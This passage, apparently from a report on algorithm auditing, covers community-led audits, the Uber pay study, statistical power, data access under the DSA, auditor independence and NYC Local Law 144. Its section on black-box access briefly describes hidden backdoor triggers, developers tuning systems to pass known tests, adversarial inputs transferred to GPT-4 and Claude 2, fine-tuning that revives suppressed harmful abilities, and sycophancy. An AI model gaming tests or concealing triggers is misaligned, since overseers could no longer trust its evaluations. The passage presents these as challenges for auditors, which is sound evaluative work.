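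Comparing cities could help separate the two explanations. If pay fell first in London and only later in places that switched in the summer, dynamic pricing would be a more likely cause. However, Uber has not announced when each region switched, and most of the drivers in the study worked in London.

### The Eticas method

Access requests suit drivers, who each have years of records with one company. Other groups may have to collect evidence in other ways. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, adapt the nine steps of Eticas's adversarial guide so that an organised community has a role in each:

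1. **Choose a system.** Community members describe the harm, and the auditors check whether outsiders can test the system at all.
2. **Study the context.** The auditors interview people about their experience of the system and read up on the technology and the law.
3. **Map the people involved.** These include the developer, the staff who use the system and the people it affects, who may never see it.
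4. **Check feasibility.** The group works out which data it can get legally.
5. **Build alliances.** The auditors look for organisations that affected people already trust.
6. **Design the method.** Both sides agree on the questions, the timetable and how they will use the results.
7. **Collect data.** Participants give written consent, and the auditors remove identifying details.
8. **Analyse the data.** The community helps to interpret its own experience, and the auditors explain the technical parts.
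9. **Recommend changes.** The findings should be in a form that the community can use. A web page of the same title by the Eticas Foundation mentions campaigns, proposals to lawmakers and lawsuits.

How much community members can contribute to an audit depends heavily on its method. They can help design and run experiments with real users, but can do little more than advise when auditors scrape a website or read source code.

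Eticas used this approach to audit RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Hardly any data about its use or results were public. Eticas worked with Iridia, a prisoners' rights organisation, which found people to interview, won their trust and helped conduct the interviews. The interviewees included prisoners, a person who validated the system's results, and the prison psychologists and social educators who enter information into it. Eticas also tested the software's predictions statistically, using other data in place of the official records.

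The interviews showed that prisoners were the least aware that the system existed, although it affected their lives. Prison staff said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its risk estimates. An auditor with only the source code would have missed this, which matters a great deal if the prison service relies on staff to catch the software's mistakes. But interviews can't establish how often the software is wrong. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues call its results "dubious" without giving an error rate, and report no response from the Catalan authorities. In the VioGén audit, Spain's interior ministry did not take up Eticas's offer to work together.

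In another audit, Eticas set out to test whether ride-hailing apps offer higher prices or worse service in Roma neighbourhoods in Spain. Many Roma families live in informal settlements that do not appear in official records, so Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied a dataset of their locations that Eticas could not find elsewhere. Eticas had not finished the audit in January 2025.

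The term "community-led" overstates the role of communities in some of this work. Iridia speaks for prisoners but is not an organisation of prisoners. In the test of an insurer's face-scanning assistant, a Down syndrome organisation called Cedown Jerez recruited the volunteers, who mainly contributed their data. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of participation has varied. An organisation's contacts and knowledge can be essential to an audit even if the people it represents never decide its purpose.

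In December 2025 DIVERSIFAIR, an EU-funded project on fairness in AI, released a *Community-Led AI Audit Guide* written by Eticas. According to Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025), the guide explains how to audit a system without inside access, using seven methods that range from automated testing to interviews, and includes European case studies. It is meant for communities, campaigners, journalists, researchers and data scientists. The guide should make it easier to start an audit, but a new group will still need trusted contacts like Iridia's, or lawyers to pursue unanswered data requests.

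### Can a group with a stake produce sound evidence?

Worker Info Exchange wants a ban on dynamic pay, and its Dutch counterpart, WIE International, is suing Uber. The researchers also took sides. They wrote that they hoped to help bring about justice for gig workers, and Binns told TaxiPoint that Uber's algorithms were "squeezing drivers while fleecing customers". The BBC says Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while the paper names an Oxford Martin School programme as its funder. Whoever funded the study, readers can reasonably ask whether the team would have published results that favoured Uber.

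The paper reports that Uber's mean share had not changed and that some drivers earned more. It also uses Uber's own definition of hourly pay, which makes the fall in hourly pay look much smaller.

Other choices favoured the drivers. When Uber calculates its share, it subtracts discounts to passengers and costs such as London's congestion charge, which it passes on to drivers. The researchers did not subtract these, partly because they could not link the costs to particular trips. They also argued that the full price is what Uber thinks a trip is worth. This argument is unconvincing for discounts, because Uber never receives that money. Leaving out the deductions tends to make Uber's share look larger, so the rise in the median from 25% to 29% may be somewhat overstated.

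One safeguard is to fix the questions and calculations before anyone sees the data, so that the auditors can't try several and keep the most damaging result. The Uber team instead developed its questions while looking at drivers' data with them. That helped the drivers take part, since it is easier to comment on a chart than on a research plan. A group could get both benefits by developing its questions on one batch of records, publishing the plan, and then applying it to drivers whose records nobody has looked at.

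Publishing the code and data, as Binns and colleagues did, lets critics repeat the calculations. Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's COMPAS data that way. But publication doesn't show whether the drivers who volunteered were typical of all drivers. Uber is best placed to check this because it has every driver's records, but its statement about the study gave no figure for hourly pay.

Outside analysts are another safeguard, and the lawsuit has produced a second analysis. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that WIE International filed the case in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It hired Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate how much drivers in the UK and the Netherlands had lost. The provisional results are in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the writ:

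| | Drivers in the data who earned less | Average loss among them, per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 66.7% | £5,337 |
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 |

Both shares are lower than the 82% in the Oxford study (93 of 114), and in the Netherlands more than half of the drivers did not lose out. It is somewhat reassuring that analysts working for the claimants reported this. But Oxera also used records from access requests, so its samples may have the same bias. A litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, also has a financial stake in the outcome. Under WIE International's terms for drivers, it covers the costs and earns a success fee if the drivers win compensation. At trial, Uber could challenge Oxera's figures with its own experts and more complete data, which is a tougher test than any safeguard a campaign group can arrange for itself.

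Campaigners and journalists can also overstate careful results. In November 2025 the news site Storyboard18 wrote that the Oxford research indicated that 82% of Uber drivers in the UK were earning less per hour, although the figure covers only 114 volunteers. Worker Info Exchange estimated that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year. According to TaxiPoint, it based this on a rise in Uber's worldwide commission from 20% to 30%. In the UK records, however, Uber's mean share was 25% both before and after dynamic pricing. Auditors can't control how others use their work, but they can state beside each headline figure whom it covers.

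A group's evidence can be useful even if it doesn't settle a dispute, because it can persuade a more neutral body to investigate. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them. Gore-Langton (2026) explains in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the case began with complaints from French drivers whom Uber had suspended on suspicion of fraud. The drivers had an obvious interest in the outcome, but a public authority with its own powers to investigate made the decision. Uber says it will challenge the fine.

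## What different kinds of access allow an auditor to establish

Drivers with their own pay records, engineers reading source code and researchers submitting test CVs can prove different things when they audit an algorithm. Even to support the simple claim that a system selects one group more often than another, an auditor needs to see enough of its decisions.

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool the CVs of 500 men and 500 women, and it accepts 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The selection-rate gap is 10 percentage points, but another 1,000 CVs would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures roughly how much the gap varies from one random sample to the next. If p₁ and p₀ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of CVs, then

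standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

The standard error of the gap here is √(0.25/500 + 0.24/500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. The conventional 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points, so the true gap probably lies between 4 and 16 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. An observed gap of 5 points would be smaller than the margin, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the tool treats men and women alike. With 100 CVs per group, the margin grows to about 14 points, too wide to confirm even the 10-point gap.

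An auditor planning a test also needs to know how likely it is to detect a gap that really exists. If the tool accepts half of all men, the chances are:

| CVs per group | 95% margin | Chance of detecting a true 10-point gap | Chance of detecting a true 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 14 points | 30% | 11% |
| 500 | about 6 points | 89% | 35% |
| 2,000 | about 3 points | almost 100% | 89% |

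The smaller group contributes most of the error. If the auditor sends 900 men's CVs and only 100 women's, the margin of error is 10 points instead of 6, although the total is still 1,000. This makes gaps for small groups, such as disabled women, hard to measure.

An auditor needs far fewer queries when the inputs are matched. Suppose the auditor sends 500 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If 60 succeed only under the man's name and 10 only under the woman's, the gap is again 10 points, but the margin of error is about 3 points. Differences in quality between CVs no longer add to the error, because each CV is sent under both names.

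These margins cover only the luck of the draw. If the CVs don't resemble those of real applicants, sending more of them won't help.

### What an auditor can learn from a provider's data

Auditors who can't send queries to a system depend on the data they can get. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to see how much different kinds of data would mislead an auditor. They used public records of 25,835 people who left prison on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict reoffending and another to predict who had public health insurance, then looked for racial gaps in the predictions.

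The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access:

1. They received only totals for each group, showing how many people the model had classified rightly and wrongly. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked from such totals in 2021 when it investigated the tax authority's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. Its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.
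2. They received individual records together with the model's predictions, as ProPublica did for COMPAS, or could run the records through the model themselves.
3. They received individual records without predictions, but knew the type of model and its settings. They trained a copy on 70% of the records and measured the gap on the rest. The French group La Quadrature du Net was in a similar position in 2023, when it rebuilt a fraud-detection model used by the family benefits agency and tested it on invented claimants.

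The researchers first used complete data to find the range that contained 95% of estimates of the gap. They then damaged the data in various ways and counted how many estimates still fell within that range.

The totals still gave good estimates after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. They used differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single person from published figures. A smaller value of its parameter, ε, means more noise and stronger protection. On the full datasets, every estimate stayed within the range with ε at 0.5 or 1. With only 1,000 people, an ε much below 0.5 could lead to wrong conclusions. An agency could routinely publish such totals at little risk to anyone's privacy, but an auditor who has only totals can't regroup people or investigate why a gap exists.

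Individual records allow both, but the results were more fragile. The figures below are averages over the two datasets and over models with small and large gaps, except for the last row, which gives the highest figure in any single case.

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the range, with predictions | Estimates within the range, without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the records on which to measure the gap | 68% | 68% |
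| Records that lacked the least important predictor | 54% | 25% |
| Records with 1% of the key values missing, for the disadvantaged group only | 72% | 25% |
| Synthetic records | at most 7% | at most 8% |

An estimate outside the range may be only slightly off, and the auditor may still draw the right conclusion. But small samples sometimes showed a bias against the wrong race. When the reoffending model had a true gap of 7 points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500.

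That is much worse than the standard error would predict. Chance alone should reverse the sign of a 7-point gap in about 1% of samples of 1,000 and about 5% of samples of 500. The simulations probably gave higher figures because they also retrained the model on a new split of the data each time and resampled the results. An auditor who tests one fixed system doesn't have that extra variation, so the lower figures are a better guide.

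When values were missing only for the disadvantaged group, a fair model looked biased and a very biased one looked somewhat fairer. A missing predictor caused problems only if the auditor had to generate the model's predictions because the file did not already contain them. The auditor may be unable to notice the omission, since outsiders rarely have a full list of a model's predictors.

Synthetic records did worst. A program generates these records to resemble those of real people, and some consultancies recommend them as a way to audit without exposing personal data. The synthetic data made every gap in the real data look smaller. Data from PrivBayes, one of the four generators, showed equal treatment every time, however large the true gap was.

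The simulations may exaggerate some of these problems. To create a large gap, the researchers relabelled most people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group. Any damage that changes a prediction weakens this artificial link between group and prediction, so the gap shrinks more easily than it might in a system with a long-standing bias. But synthetic data also performed badly when the researchers did not relabel anyone, so the warning about it is convincing.

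Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) conclude in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* that people should take evidence of a large gap seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data usually hide gaps. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an auditor should first check whether one group's records have more missing values than another's, because that is when their simulations produced false alarms.

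### Auditors who pool their queries

Providers often cap the number of queries an auditor can send. This can be a reasonable precaution, since someone with unlimited queries could in principle reconstruct the model. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) studied whether auditors with limited queries should pool them. If one auditor tests a lending model for a gender gap and another tests it for a racial gap, each can use the model's answers to the other's queries, because every applicant has both a gender and a race.

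The auditors could choose their own queries and share the answers afterwards, or agree in advance which queries to send. The researchers tested both methods in simulations on three datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data, and treated the recorded outcomes as the model's answers. With two auditors, pooling reduced the average error by 17% to 25% compared with working alone, and the two methods did about equally well.

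As more auditors joined, planning queries in advance performed comparatively worse. The planners divided people into every combination of the characteristics under study and sent the same number of queries about each. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations. In the largest dataset, five auditors had 2,500 queries between them, or about 78 per combination. If one combination made up 30% of the population, a random sample of 2,500 would include about 750 such people, but the planners would have only 78. Those 78 answers would still count for 30% of the final estimate, so any error in them would affect it strongly. The planners would also use many queries on combinations that hardly anyone belonged to.

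Each new characteristic doubles the number of combinations, but the largest combination doesn't shrink nearly as fast. In all three datasets, with m characteristics, it contained at least 1/(2m) of the people. De Vos and colleagues prove that if this pattern continues, the planners' error eventually grows without limit. In the simulations, adding a fifth auditor barely helped the planners or made their error larger, but it always helped auditors who shared afterwards.

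The problem comes from splitting queries equally across combinations of characteristics. The ideal plan would avoid it by sending more queries about combinations that are large or have varied outcomes, but the auditors would have to know in advance how much the outcomes vary. The finding also applies only to auditors who study one characteristic at a time. An auditor who wants to know how a lender treats Black women needs plenty of Black women in the sample, and an equal split could provide them.

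### Whether black-box access is enough

More queries reduce sampling error, but Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit however many queries the auditor sends. They give five reasons:

1. A system has too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.
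2. Auditors can't study the parts of the system separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped the answer.
3. The results depend on which inputs the auditors chose, and can mislead them. A developer who knows the tests can also change how the system responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
4. Auditors can't reliably explain a decision from outside. If they ask a language model for its reasons, the answer often doesn't match the process that produced the decision.
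5. Black-box tests give developers little help with repairs. A developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but the cause may remain.

The huge number of possible inputs matters much more for some claims than for others. Nobody can try every message to a chatbot, so a thousand harmless replies don't prove that it will never give instructions for making a weapon. But an auditor can estimate a hiring tool's selection rates within a known margin by testing a random sample of real applicants. A black-box audit can also establish that a problem exists without revealing how to fix it, as when Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial software misclassified darker-skinned women.

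White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor who has the model's parameters can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output, and use this to adjust the input step by step towards a failure. This works especially well on images, where each pixel can change slightly. It is harder with text, but researchers have found ways to do it, and the resulting inputs often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to try.

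Auditors without access to a model's parameters can sometimes attack it using another model's parameters. Researchers have computed attacks on models with public parameters and then used them successfully on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose parameters were secret. An adversarial auditor could do the same, though an attack designed for one model doesn't always work on another.

With white-box access, auditors can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. Developers often train models not to use harmful abilities picked up from internet text. If a small amount of fine-tuning brings such an ability back, the developer had only suppressed it, and anyone who obtained the model could restore it. Some companies let customers fine-tune models without seeing the parameters, so this test doesn't always require white-box access.

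Outsiders have the most difficulty showing that a model doesn't have a fault. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal computations. If it can't, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

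An auditor with access to a model's internals can use a program to look for information about a user's politics. The result is useful evidence of whether the model panders to the user, but it isn't conclusive. The program might fail because the model stores the information in a form the program can't read. Success doesn't prove pandering, since a model can represent a user's politics without changing its answers. The auditor would still need to read the conversations.

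Auditors can learn some things only from documents and staff. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the formula could have questioned the weights from the start, whereas an outsider would have struggled to work them out from the feed alone.

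Cen and Alur think that any meaningful audit needs at least black-box access. Developers can train many different models from the same data, and even models with the same design and training method may behave differently. An auditor who reads the documents without testing the finished model can therefore find warning signs but can't establish what the system does. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets and can cover situations that haven't yet arisen. An auditor can use the same test on rival products, or on one product after an update, because the test doesn't depend on how the products work inside.

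These two positions are compatible, since access can be necessary without being sufficient. In an earlier draft, Cen and Alur went further and called black-box access "often sufficient". They are right when an auditor is measuring gaps in selection rates, which concern only a system's outcomes. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when an auditor must show that a model has no dangerous ability or hidden trigger.

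How much evidence an auditor needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law allows a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups to differ by up to 5 percentage points, and data on 500 applicants from each group show a gap of 2 points, with a margin of error of 6 points. If the auditor presumes that the tool is legal, it passes, because the data don't prove that the gap exceeds 5 points. If the auditor presumes that it is illegal, it fails, because the true gap could be as large as 8 points.

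Cen and Alur point out that this choice affects how much data a provider wants to share. A provider that has to prove its tool legal has a reason to supply more. For example, with 5,000 applicants per group and the same result, the margin would fall to 2 points and the tool would pass. If the tool is presumed legal, the provider is safer handing over as little as possible. The rules for New York City's hiring law require an audit to have enough data to be "statistically significant", but they don't specify which presumption applies.

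### When the auditor and the public see different systems

Cen and Alur write that black-box tests are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system behaves in practice, but they also list this among the problems that still need work. The more cautious statement is right when a provider arranges the access, because a cooperative audit produces evidence about the system that the provider showed the auditor. Its conclusions apply to the system the public uses only if that system behaves in the same way.

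The system an auditor tests can differ from the one in use, even without any dishonesty. The provider may update the model after the audit, or a client may choose a different cut-off. The auditor may also test the model without the filters included in the finished product. A dishonest provider could build a special version for the audit or alter its records. This problem is milder for adversarial auditors because they access the system in the same way as ordinary users, although a platform may recognise their accounts and treat them differently.

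Auditors can reduce the risk of being misled by observing the provider at work, as the pymetrics auditors did when they watched an employee build a model, or by having nearly the same access as an employee. These measures help little if auditors receive only a data file, because a provider can mislead them without falsifying any records. Suppose an employer has accepted 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,000 of 5,000 women, a gap of 10 points. It gives the auditor records for 500 men and 500 women, chosen so that 225 in each group were accepted. Every record is genuine, but the gap has disappeared. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the sample.

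Data from users offer an independent check. An auditor can use them in two ways.

The simpler way is to compare the provider's file with screenshots, emails or payment records donated by applicants or drivers. If the file is supposed to be complete, a missing or different record needs an explanation. If the provider has altered 5% of the records and 60 people chosen at random donate theirs, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Volunteers aren't a random sample, but a single unexplained mismatch would still be a reason to distrust the file. The auditor should keep the donors' names secret until the provider has delivered its data, because otherwise the provider could leave those donors' records intact and alter others.

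The other way is to send the same inputs through the auditor's connection and through ordinary accounts, and compare the outputs one by one. This is much more sensitive than measuring the selection-rate gap separately on each side. With 500 different CVs per group on each side, the two gaps could differ by almost 9 percentage points by chance alone. But if the system has no random element, even one CV that gets different scores on the two sides is informative. Language models usually do have a random element, so the auditor has to repeat each input many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears.

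User data can't settle every question, since rejected applicants, for example, may not know their scores. The source of the data also matters. The Uber drivers got their files from Uber through data requests, so a match with other Uber files would be weaker evidence than a match with the drivers' bank statements. A company trying to deceive an auditor would still have to alter both sets of files in the same way.

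### Access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

If a provider refuses to share anything, the auditor may be able to rely on a law that compels it to. Researchers used to depend on platforms' voluntary schemes for data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives them a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

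Article 40(12) covers data that are already public, and researchers apply to the platform for them. Article 40(4) covers internal data. To get these, a researcher has to go through a regulator:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, describing the data and the "systemic risk" they want to study, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether the researcher meets the conditions. For most of the platforms, this is the Irish regulator.
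3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. Under Irish law, which the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* gives in its amended form, the platform must then provide access.

Researchers first have to work out what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but under the European Commission's detailed rules these need not be complete and should not limit what researchers request. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial in a September 2026 talk, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

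Researchers have also asked for the results of experiments in which platforms test new features on some of their users. These could be especially valuable because, if the platform picked the users at random, an auditor could learn the effect of a change in the ranking, which is very hard to find out from outside.

The process has been slow. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), and applications opened on 28 October. In May 2026, a Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). That month the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). Bruns reports that in mid-September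 regulators had still not approved any applications for internal data.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day applications opened. Two members had already taken part in a pilot project on the procedure. The team filed its request with the Dutch regulator and received the Irish regulator's decision about 80 working days later, on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the Irish regulator found that the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers, its independence from commercial interests or its ability to keep the data secure.

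These objections concern the applicants' credentials and safeguards, not the merit of their question. Regulators have good reason to be careful with sensitive data about millions of people. But if a team that knew the procedure couldn't satisfy them, a small campaign group has little chance. Bruns reports that applicants for internal data need an academic affiliation, a data management plan and a privacy risk assessment, and must apply separately for each platform.

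The law also doesn't cover most of the systems that auditors have examined without permission, such as hiring tools, reoffending scores and welfare algorithms. It does now cover one major AI product, ChatGPT. The Act has no category for AI services, but the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web.

Even a successful applicant must rely on the platform to extract the data. The Act requires platforms to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data unless this would make the research impossible. A platform that did so by supplying synthetic records could hide the disparities the researcher wanted to measure, as simulations by Zaccour and colleagues demonstrated. Weller advises researchers to combine data obtained under the Act with scraped and donated data. Donated records would also let them check whether the platform's files match what its users saw.

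## Who chooses, pays and limits the auditor

An auditor with enough access to find a fault may still have reasons not to look for it or report it. Whether an auditor is independent depends on the answers to five questions:

- Who selects the auditor?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope?
- Who decides what to publish?
- Does the auditor need the provider's business in future?

An auditor is often independent of the provider on some of these questions but not on others. The pymetrics auditors, for example, accepted payment from the company but kept the right to publish. The table gives the answers for three audits from earlier sections. It also lists the people other than the provider whose support the auditor needs.

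| | COMPAS (adversarial) | pymetrics (cooperative) | Uber pay (close to community-led) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selects the auditor** | ProPublica, itself | company and researchers, by agreement | researchers and Worker Info Exchange, by agreement |
| **Pays** | ProPublica | company | an Oxford research programme, according to the paper |
| **Sets the scope** | ProPublica | both sides, by contract | drivers, organisers and researchers |
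| **Decides on publication** | ProPublica | researchers, after the company removes secrets | researchers |
| **Needs the provider's future business** | no | not much, as academics | no |
| **Needs other support** | readers and funders | research funders | Worker Info Exchange, for drivers' records |

ProPublica was the most independent of the provider, but a news organisation needs stories that people will read. The Oxford researchers relied on a campaign group for their data and might have lost access by angering it. An outside auditor can also have commercial interests. Eticas audits companies without their permission. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas.ai built to help employers comply with New York City's hiring law. The same employers could be customers for the software and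 targets of an audit.

Readers should be most suspicious of findings that suit the auditor, such as a pass from an auditor hired by the company, who may be tempted to overlook faults, or a damning verdict from a campaigner, who may be tempted to exaggerate them. A finding that goes against the auditor's interest, like the Dutch figures from the Uber claimants' consultants, deserves more trust.

### Is a hired auditor better than self-assessment?

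Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compare AI audits with US audits in fields such as finance, pollution control and health care. They argue that an outside audit may work no better than self-assessment if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the auditor's scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their judgements. Car owners are much less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails their car, so lenient stations win business. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Evidence is mixed on whether making clients change auditors regularly helps, because a new auditor has a fresh eye but knows less about the client. Auditors who also sell the client other services, such as consulting,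 have often given more favourable audits, although one study found no such effect on expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

Control over access can also distort an audit. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of factory inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The inspectors missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. In another study, patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

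Raji and colleagues also say that pymetrics compromised its auditors' independence by helping to frame their questions. The agreed scope did leave out important matters, and when a company helps set the scope, the auditor may be unable to add questions the company would rather avoid. A narrow question is not a fault in itself, and Raji and colleagues recommend precise ones, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of US housing law.

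The evidence on consequences is weaker. One study found that food businesses complied better when they knew inspection results would be published, but other studies found that similar schemes had no effect. A review of restaurant grading in ten US jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent grades.

Even if all three conditions hold, a hired auditor may still be better than the company's own staff. The studies mostly compare outside auditors working under different arrangements, and Raji and colleagues say only that the two "may be" indistinguishable. Pymetrics paid for its audit, but the audit could still have disproved the company's claim. The argument works better as a warning about audits that have all three weaknesses.

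Lam and colleagues think that an auditor paid by the client can be independent, as financial auditors are supposed to be, if there are strict safeguards, such as a ban on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurances. They also prefer auditors to check tests that the company has run, because auditors who run their own tests may not judge them impartially. But that leaves the company in control of the evidence, and they accept that having auditors run the tests may guard better against rubber-stamping. One auditor could instead run the tests and a second could review them, so that the company wouldn't control the evidence.

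Both groups have interests of their own. Clients pay Lam and colleagues' firm for audits. Raji and colleagues received support from the Algorithmic Justice League and the Mozilla Foundation, which campaign for more accountability in technology.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

The best evidence that hiring arrangements change what auditors report comes from audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

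Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

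The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. During 2009 and 2010 they made four changes for the first group:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
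4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler emissions. When the engineering colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

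Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limits. The size of the average fall is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11.

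The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have done little, since an unchecked auditor could have taken the money and skipped the work.

Raji and colleagues describe the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the audited firm. Their description omits the random assignment of auditors, the repeat measurements and the bonus. The trial is strong evidence for these measures combined, but it doesn't show that a pooled fund would work alone.

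### What the trial can tell us about AI audits

The trial gives good reason to doubt that eligibility rules alone keep auditors honest. Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and penalties for lying, yet false reports were common. Laws on AI audits rely heavily on similar rules.

Repeat checks would also suit some AI audits. Two auditors with the same records of job applicants should calculate the same impact ratio, so a public body could recheck a random fifth of all bias audits. An auditor who had falsified ten audits would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

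An audit of whether a social media platform has done enough to protect elections is much harder to recheck than a pollution audit, because there is no agreed measurement to repeat and two honest auditors could reach different verdicts. The auditor may also need months to understand the platform, whereas the pollution auditors spent about a day on each plant visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about a client.

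False reporting may also be less common among AI auditors than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors charged less than the measurements cost. Auditors who value their reputation have more to lose by lying, although Duflo and colleagues note that reputation did not ensure reliable reporting among large US financial firms. Gujarat's plants had a strong reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could shut them down, but an accurate AI audit may change little if nobody can act on it.

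### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results.

In New York City, an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool can choose the auditor or rely on an audit arranged by the tool's vendor. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or vendor, helped to develop or distribute the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. Being paid for the audit doesn't disqualify them. The city has no list of approved auditors, and employers don't have to act on a bad result, though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

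The law removes some decisions about scope from the client's control. Auditors must report impact ratios for combinations of race and sex, which the pymetrics auditors had agreed not to examine. But companies can influence scope before a law takes effect. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes research that found industry lobbying had helped to shape the law's narrow focus on race and sex, which leaves out disability, age and pregnancy. Cen and Alur also point out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor hired by the employer or vendor must settle much of this with the client.

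For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other factors, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations.

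An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the results and keep them private, even though the law requires publication. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, while published evidence of bias could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case.

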